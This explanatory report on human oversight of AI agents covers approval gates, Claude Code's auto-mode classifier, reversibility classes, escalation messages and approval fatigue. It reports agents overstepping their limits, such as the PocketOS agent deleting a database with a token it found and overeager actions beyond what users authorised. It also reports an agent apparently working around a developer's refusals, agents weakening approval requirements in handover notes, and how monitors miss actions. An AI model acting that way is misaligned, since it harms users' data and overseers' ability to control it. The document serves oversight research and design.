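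IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. A clerk who can refund up to $100 couldn't authorise the agent to refund $240. The rule stops people from using an agent to get around their own limits, but it wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because Crane was entitled to delete his own company's database. IMDA also recommends giving an agent only the minimum access its task requires, usually for a limited time.

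IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the approval system fails, whether because no supervisor is reachable or because the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. The second case matters more for PocketOS, where nobody seems to have written a policy for deleting storage with a token the agent happened to find.

IMDA prefers to limit an agent through the surrounding software rather than through instructions in its prompt. An agent can misread or lose an instruction, but it can't use a tool that the software blocks.

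The framework includes two companies' versions of such rules. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) can last permanently for a project or command. Network requests need approval, and separate allow, ask and deny rules govern external tools. Organisations can loosen the defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. It seems odd that approval can last longer for shell commands than for file edits, since a shell command can often do more damage. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring commands and asking again when one looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved that kind of command.

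Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

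### What can be undone?

Dayos classifies access requests as "fully reversible." An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but the person who had it may already have copied confidential files. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats access changes as hard to recover from and proposes five classes of action, each with a default policy.

| Class | What recovery involves | Default policy |
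|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action that puts things right at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without authorisation |

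Their software treats any action it doesn't recognise as R4.

An undo command doesn't prove that an action is reversible. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. In another experiment, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but destroyed a row that someone had since added. Both recoveries would have passed a check that only compared the state before the agent acted with the state after the recovery.

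Agreeing on the classes is also hard. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft labels and agreed with only 75, rating 67 actions harder to reverse and six easier. This disagreement suggests that organisations need to say what counts as an effect and who would carry out the recovery. It doesn't measure the labels' accuracy, because Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested.

Reversibility is also different from importance. If the retailer can reclaim a mistaken refund for $40 in staff time, the payment belongs in R2. The email telling the customer about it belongs in R4, because the retailer can't undo it once the customer has read it. Without a judgement about severity, the classes would let the agent pay $240 from an approved budget but not send a routine email about the payment. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility shouldn't replace judgements about severity or authorisation.

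Sorting actions this way may not reduce interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing produced 1,895. On a small set of 29 attacks, their rules paused the harmful action every time, while the simpler rule paused it in 18. The whole difference came from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leak.

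### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code combines fixed rules with the judgement of a second model. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March. Claude Code had previously asked users before running commands or changing files, and they approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files in the project folder, because developers can review those edits through version control. Narrow permissions that the user has already granted, such as permission to run a particular formatting tool, still apply. A separate classifier judges most other actions, including other shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file changes outside the project.

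The classifier first runs a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. The monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident did not have this protection.

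Under Anthropic's instructions to the classifier, only the user's messages can give authority, so a choice that the agent makes for itself doesn't count as authorised unless the user has approved it. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found several jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this because the user hadn't identified that job, which might have belonged to somebody else. The refund agent makes the same kind of choice when it decides which camera "the second one" means. At PocketOS, the agent chose both the token and the deletion, so under this principle neither was authorised.

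This test is about permission, so the agent can fail it even when it has correctly guessed what the user wants. A request also has to be specific to count as permission. Anthropic says in its documentation that "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

Users and organisations can add firmer rules. Some block an action before the classifier evaluates it, and others always require a person's approval. The classifier also has "hard deny" rules, which apply even when the user explicitly requests the action. The built-in one blocks sending confidential data outside the organisation.

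When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the process, in line with IMDA's advice to deny actions when approval fails.

In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

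On its own, auto mode's fast first-stage filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second stage greatly reduced needless blocks but let more overeager actions through. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, these error rates make the second stage worthwhile only when a missed overeager action is less than about 780 times as harmful as a needless block. So auto mode also has an implicit weighting of the two mistakes, which Anthropic set without knowing how much harm either would do to each user.

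Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August, partly because auto mode had blocked far more dangerous commands in a study than human reviewers had. In October the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps. The classifier now receives more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

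Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager actions. Even with a second model judging the agent's actions, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is one of IMDA's checkpoints.

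### Fixed rules or judgement?

The main advantage of a fixed rule is that people can predict what it will do. The accountable person can read a rule such as "ask about refunds above $500", test it before the agent goes live and explain it to a customer. A classifier is harder to predict, and testing it gives only an estimate of how often it will be wrong.

Fixed rules can also stop useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that blocks an agent's changes unless it can find a sufficiently good way to reverse them. The gate relies on a hand-written description of what each tool does and how to undo it. Across six models and three kinds of simulated customer service (airline, retail and telecom), average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did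 worse. On retail tasks, the strongest model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented. The gate also refused actions outright instead of asking a person, who might have approved some of them. Still, the results suggest that a rule can help a weak agent but hold back a stronger one, and that a retailer should reconsider its rules when it changes models.

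The other weakness is that lists have gaps. Anthropic says of its own list of permissions to set aside that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The rules tested by Zheng and colleagues caught every example that used the expected phrases, but none when the researchers expressed the same 30 ideas in other words. The PocketOS agent's rule about git commands had a similar gap.

An organisation can decide what an agent does when its list doesn't cover an action. For consequential actions, it is safer to make the agent ask about anything the list doesn't allow than to let it do anything the list doesn't forbid. A missing entry then leads to a needless stop instead of possible harm. Both IMDA and Waghmare and Sufi choose this default. But it works only if the software can tell that an action is missing from the list. Zheng's rules couldn't do this, because they couldn't distinguish an urgent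 message in unfamiliar words from a harmless one.

IMDA recommends fixed safeguards, especially for higher-risk actions, but says a model may work better where risks are hard to define in advance, as with harmful content. The retailer could use fixed rules to check amounts, payment accounts and permissions, and a model to spot messages that are ambiguous or contradict the order record. The agent would apply its 95% threshold only to requests that passed both checks.

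Whether a fixed review rule saves money depends on how accurate the agent's confidence is. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a $600 refund is due, and a wrong payment would lose the full $600. If its confidence is accurate, paying without review loses $6 on average, so a $12 review costs $6 more than it saves. If the agent is right in only 90% of such cases, paying without review loses $60 on average, and the review saves a net $48. The rule therefore saves money if the agent is wrong more than 2% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. The retailer can check this by auditing its large refunds.

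## What should the agent tell the accountable person?

When the refund agent escalates a request, the $12 review is worth the money only if the reviewer decides better than the agent would have. The reviewer may know nothing about the case beyond the agent's message. If the message gives only reasons to agree with the agent, the reviewer will probably agree, even when the agent is wrong.

### What an escalation message contains

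IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear. Requests should leave out long logs and raw data but include useful details such as the action's risk or a confidence score. IMDA also suggests matching the way a person responds to the kind of decision. A person can approve or reject access to a database, but it may be more productive to let them edit a complicated plan before the agent carries it out.

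The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026) recommends that an agent show exactly which input it needs from a person. Matsnev tested prompts that get the agent to state its concerns, any missing information and the alternatives it considered, as well as its confidence.

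Together, these suggest that a usable message should cover:

- the proposed action
- its effect, and whether anyone can undo it
- what the agent doesn't know
- what it has checked
- how confident it is, and on what basis
- the alternatives
- what happens if nobody replies

Suppose that in the camera case, where the customer asks to return "the second one", the agent does escalate. A poor message might read:

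> Refund request: $240 for a camera. I reviewed the customer's message, the order history and our returns policy. The customer clearly stated which item they want to return, and it is eligible for a refund. I am 90% confident the refund is due. Approve or deny?

A better one might read:

> Which camera is the customer returning? They wrote "the second one", and the order lists camera A, which is returnable, and camera B, a final sale. I propose refunding $240 for camera A. We can't reclaim the money afterwards. I checked the order and the returns policy, and I asked the customer on Monday and Wednesday which camera they meant, but they haven't replied. I'm 90% confident that they mean A, because only A is returnable. In our last audit, 80 of 100 refunds at this confidence were right. We could instead phone the customer or refuse the refund. If nobody replies by 5 pm on Friday, I will not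 pay, and I will ask the customer again.

The poor message doesn't mention the second camera, so the reviewer has no reason to suspect a mistake. It also presents the agent's guess as a fact ("clearly stated"). The better message opens with the question the reviewer has to settle and quotes the words that caused the doubt. It also states that a wrong payment would be final, which the reviewer needs to know to decide how much care to take.

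Nobody can check the claim "carefully reviewed." A list of what the agent checked saves the reviewer from repeating the work and shows that nobody has phoned the customer yet. In the better message, the agent also states what the 90% refers to and how reliable that figure has been. At the audited rate of 80%, the expected loss is twice what it would be at 90%.

A reviewer who can only approve or deny has no obvious way to find out more. The last line specifies what happens if the reviewer doesn't reply, in line with IMDA's deny-by-default advice. If the reviewer isn't allowed to accept a $240 loss for the retailer, the message should also name the accountable person who is.

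### What reviewers do with more information

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how much reviewers of approval requests could see. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

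Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four designs.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
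| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last design shows the user's instruction as a quotation, the exact action, and a short summary of the action's effect, linked to the evidence. For the invoices, the reviewer reads in the summary that the attachment was built from raw rows and would go to the auditor, and must judge whether that is allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two designs. Still, the organised version took only 17 seconds longer than the short description, which adds 17 cents to a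 review if a reviewer's time costs $36 an hour.

Even the best group was right only 81% of the time. The refund agent, at 90% confidence, should ask only if its reviewer is right more than 95% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and the volunteers weren't judging their own company's business. But a retailer shouldn't assume that a good message is enough to make its reviewers reliable.

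### How people read a confidence figure

People are poor judges of whether a language model is right when they see only its answer and explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three models, asked how likely each answer was to be correct, and measured the models' confidence from their token probabilities. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model's internal signals can contain information about its reliability that doesn't reach the reader.

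When the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", people's confidence in the answers rose and fell accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. A refund reviewer without access to the order record or the customer would be in the same position.

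People disagree about what confidence figures mean, even though numbers seem more exact than words. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about these figures. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

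Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer expressed high or low confidence through a label ("high" or "low"), a percentage (85% or 30%) or its wording. Despite the large gap in stated confidence, people rated high-confidence answers only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale. The format didn't clearly affect these ratings, although people initially trusted the chatbot slightly less when they saw percentages than when they saw labels.

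Participants' trust in the chatbot fell most when they learned that an answer it had given confidently was wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable. But an agent that deliberately understates its confidence causes needless reviews, so reporting its audited success rate is a better way to avoid overconfidence.

American intelligence analysts use a fixed scale of probability terms, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The scale defines what the writer means, but readers who don't know it may still interpret the words differently. The bands are also wide. In the refund case, "very likely" would cover average losses from $12 to $48. The retailer could use these terms if it put the number beside them.

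None of these experiments tested ranges. A range can show how uncertain the estimate of the agent's success rate is. An audit that finds 80 of 100 refunds correct is compatible with a true rate of about 71% to 87%. That whole range is below the 95% threshold, so it doesn't change the decision. If the range were 93% to 97%, the retailer would need more audits to know whether the agent should ask. In a message to the reviewer, "80 of 100" is probably easier to understand than a range and still shows how small the sample was.

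More detail about uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding errors. Showing it for the relations between facts led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty display instead. General hedging doesn't help much either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Instead of "I may be wrong about this refund," the agent can say "the order lists two cameras," which gives the reviewer something to check.

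### Explanations can mislead

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Similarly, research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

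Explanations don't always have this effect. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's confidence and self-reported reliance were about the same in all three groups. They were somewhat more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high.

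An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer information that isn't obvious from the proposed action. IMDA's framework describes how Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated shell commands in plain language. In the framework's example, CodeBuddy explains a database backup command by telling the user that the agent will compress the backup, where it will save the file, that the user will have to enter a password, and that the original database won't change. Few people could work all this out from the command itself.

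Such explanations depend on the agent's understanding of what it is about to do. At PocketOS, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If it had explained the action to Crane in plain language, it might well have given him the false reassurance that it was deleting a staging volume. The agent should therefore mark which parts of an explanation it has checked and which it has assumed, and the reviewer should be able to see the command itself.

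IMDA also warns that an agent's chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes out, may not faithfully explain its actions. The materials that Steyvers and colleagues used show how easily a model can write reasons to fit whatever level of confidence it is told to express. GPT-3.5 had answered that two carts that collide and stick together will have the same velocity. When told to sound sure, it explained that the carts stick together. When told to sound unsure about the same answer, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

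Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can influence the action, so it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But it can still leave out what mattered. The models in Tafveez's tests cited probabilities that had little effect on their choices. Reviewers should treat an agent's reasons as claims to check. Hossain and colleagues reduce the problem by taking the action, file and recipient from a log that the agent doesn't write. The retailer's software could fill in the amount, the item and the payment account, so that the agent describes only its doubt.

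### What hospitals learned about handovers

Hospitals face a similar problem at every change of shift, when one doctor has to tell another what matters about a patient. Many use a format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness (including plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

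The evidence for I-PASS is fairly good. When hospitals first introduced it among trainee doctors, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. Harvard Medical School's *Improved Hospital Handoffs Cut Adverse Events Almost Half* reports that harmful events fell by 47% in a later study of 32 hospitals. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022) reports that, in the same study, the share of written handovers with all five elements rose from 10% to 74%, and the share of spoken handovers with a good synthesis by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%.

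But the hospitals also trained and coached their staff, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, concludes that I-PASS "probably improves" patients' outcomes and that SBAR, another common format, may do so. Most of its data come from academic teaching hospitals. Better messages don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022), Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues found lasting improvement in eight of nine measures of handover quality, but no significant change in readmissions or the complications they reported.

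People can also leave out what a format asks for. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* studied emergency doctors' calls before and after they adopted an extended version of SBAR. The doctors gave a working diagnosis in about 95% of calls both times, but mentioned how severe the illness was in only 7% of calls before and 15% after, a rise that could be due to chance. Software can refuse to send a message with an empty field, but it can't easily check whether the agent's entry is useful.

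The comparison is limited because the incoming doctor is a trained colleague who takes over the patient's care and can ask questions. A refund reviewer makes one decision, often about an unfamiliar case, and the agent's answers to follow-up questions may rest on the same mistaken assumption. The retailer could still borrow the receiver's synthesis by having the reviewer choose between "refund camera A", "refuse the refund" and "phone the customer" instead of clicking "approve". A reviewer who has misunderstood the message is more likely to notice when they have to choose a specific action.

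### How doubt gets lost between agents

Suppose one agent reads the customer's message and a second agent makes the payment. The first is 90% sure that the customer means camera A, but passes on only "refund $240 for camera A". The second is 99% sure that it can carry out this instruction correctly, so it clears the 95% threshold and pays, even though the chance that the refund is right is still at most 90%.

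*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for the loss of uncertainty when an agent turns its judgement into a definite output, such as a search query or a payment instruction. The output looks the same whether the agent was certain or nearly chose something else. Adding a confidence score helps. In the paper's tests, every model was less overconfident about what it received when it was given some signal of uncertainty. But the next agent can't tell from a score of 90% whether to search again, ask the customer or get permission. The paper proposes also passing on part of the first model's internal state, which may preserve more information. A person couldn't read that, so the accountable person would still need a written record.

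Summaries can also lose doubt when they are very short. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise conversations that contained both facts and limits on their use, including hedges such as "not confirmed" and restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well the facts and the limits survived, with 1 meaning that everything survived word for word. With a 25-word maximum, facts scored at least 0.97 for each of the three main models, while the limits scored between 0.56 and 0.69. Between 25% and 39% of the limits disappeared completely. Requiring every message to be very short could therefore remove information that a reviewer needs.

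Any remaining limits have to be explicit. In a test of whether a second agent would reveal private information, GPT-5-mini did so in 35 of 48 cases when the note included the instruction to "use discretion", and in two of 48 when the note marked the information as confidential. The result probably applies to doubt as well as privacy, so "Take care with this refund" is likely to have less effect than "do not pay until the customer confirms which camera".

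A doubt can also stay in the record but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sharing a document. The handover note calls the approval a formality that can wait, and the next agent tries to send the document. Of the notes that left an unresolved approval to the next agent, 77% weakened the requirement, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 61% of cases. It never chose one when it received the requirement unchanged.

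Sun and colleagues repaired damaged notes by adding four items: an explicit stop, the condition that would lift it, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. With only the other three items and no explicit stop, it was 7%. Telling the second agent to check for authorisation cut the rate to 2%, but left the misleading note in place for whoever read it next.

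These percentages don't show how often agents lose constraints in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the handovers to put pressure on the requirement. Agents' own summaries may be less prone to a related error, which is inventing permissions or restrictions that have no basis in the record. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports that two open-weight models invented permissions in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries, and restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged.

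Most of the invented restrictions Chu examined while developing the method began when an agent concluded that an action needed approval and then recorded that conclusion as a requirement. Telling agents where real requirements come from cut such errors from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries in one set of tests. The agent should therefore give the source of each permission or restriction in a handover. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists unclear provenance, where users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it, as a type of failure.

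For the refund, the record that travels with the task could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Do not pay |
| Unresolved | Which camera the customer means |
| Who can resolve it | The customer. If they can't be reached, the refunds manager decides whether to accept the risk |
| Until then | Hold the request and ask the customer again |
| Confidence | 90% that it is camera A. In the last audit, 80 of 100 refunds at this confidence were right |
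| Evidence | The customer's original message and the order record |
| Source of the restriction | The retailer's refund policy, with its date |

Software should copy these fields from one agent to the next without summarising them. If the customer replies, the agent should change the status and attach the reply. Without these steps, the next agent can't tell whether somebody resolved the doubt or it dropped out of the record.

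## Does a person's approval make the risk theirs?

Suppose the agent escalates the camera refund and the reviewer clicks "approve", but the customer meant the final-sale camera. The log now shows that the reviewer authorised the payment, but they may not have taken on the risk if they knew too little to judge it or had no real chance to refuse.

### What a valid approval requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say a person needs four things to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to pay attention), and the intention to reduce the risk. They argue that anyone with the first three is morally responsible for how they do the job. For approval requests, these conditions amount to having information, time, competence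 and the power to refuse.

| Condition | The refund reviewer has it if | The refund reviewer lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The request quotes the customer and lists both cameras | The request says only "$240 for a camera" |
| Time | They can open the order record before deciding | Their quota allows ten seconds a request |
| Competence | They know the returns policy | They have never handled a final sale |
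| Power to refuse | A refusal stops the payment | The agent can pay some other way, or refusals count against the reviewer |

Intentions matter too, since a reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason not to look closely.

Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options". In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a developer recalls refusing several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. The developer suspected that it had found a way around the refusals. People seem to notice when their choice makes no difference. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

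A reviewer who meets the conditions is responsible for deciding carefully, but only based on the information they could see. If the message they approved mentioned only one camera, they did not accept the risk of refunding the wrong one. A reviewer would also need the retailer's authority to accept a loss on its behalf. The legal effect of an approval is a separate question.

### A planted dangerous command

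In August 2026 Anthropic reported how often people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that decides which actions to block in Claude Code's auto mode.

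| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers also stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Having them check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

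Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

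Anthropic was testing its own product and reported the results in an announcement that made auto mode the default. The classifier may do worse on other kinds of dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and developers might read more carefully when their own database is at stake, though knowing they were being evaluated probably made the testers more careful. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the classifier missed far more than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use.

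Because of these weaknesses, the 89% may not show how well the classifier does elsewhere. They cast less doubt on the finding that the reviewers did worse, since the reviewers would have had to do more than six times as well to match the classifier.

### Approvals in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

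Anthropic compared harm under the two systems using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% for flagged sessions in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity.

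This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have been found in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have had the higher rate.

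Reports of damaged files show two ways approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 such reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed (some reports fall into both groups). For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, so even an alert expert couldn't judge the risk from that prompt.

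People judge an agent's requests better when they understand them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or adding $12 of travel insurance. Participants who approved each action separately, from plain-language descriptions, blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions. They spent about eight seconds per action on average.

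That is far above 13.6%, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants saw many unrequested actions in a short session, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved the insurance because they decided they wanted it once the assistant suggested it, not because they weren't paying attention.

### Why reviewers stop looking

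Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to focus on other things when a system is reliable. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Approval fatigue comes instead from the number of requests. Even a reviewer who distrusts an agent can stop reading by the hundredth prompt. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". In the survey of 115 practitioners, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual behaviour is probably worse. About three-quarters said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges,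 which is sensible if they can recognise such requests.

Automation bias gets harder to avoid as agents improve. If the refund agent is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who checks 50 requests a day will see about five mistakes. At 99%, they will see one every two days and get much less practice at spotting them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents likewise erodes the skills that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws mainly on evidence from older kinds of automation and early studies of AI use, so the long-term effect on people who review agents remains uncertain.

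They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write requests that sound confident and are easy to skim. Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

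Inattentive review loses the retailer money. When the agent is 90% sure, one refund in ten is a mistake, so a $12 review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than half of the mistakes. This assumes the reviewer never rejects a refund that is due. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, would save an average of $3.26 per $12 review.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who adds almost nothing to safety can still end up with the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

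One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system contained too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they relied on a substitute reading, which was wrong. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Early headlines still blamed human error.

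Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she argues that their share of the blame exceeded their share of control. The same could happen to the refund reviewer. The log would record the reviewer's click, but not that the manager set the threshold at 85% or that the developer's model was overconfident.

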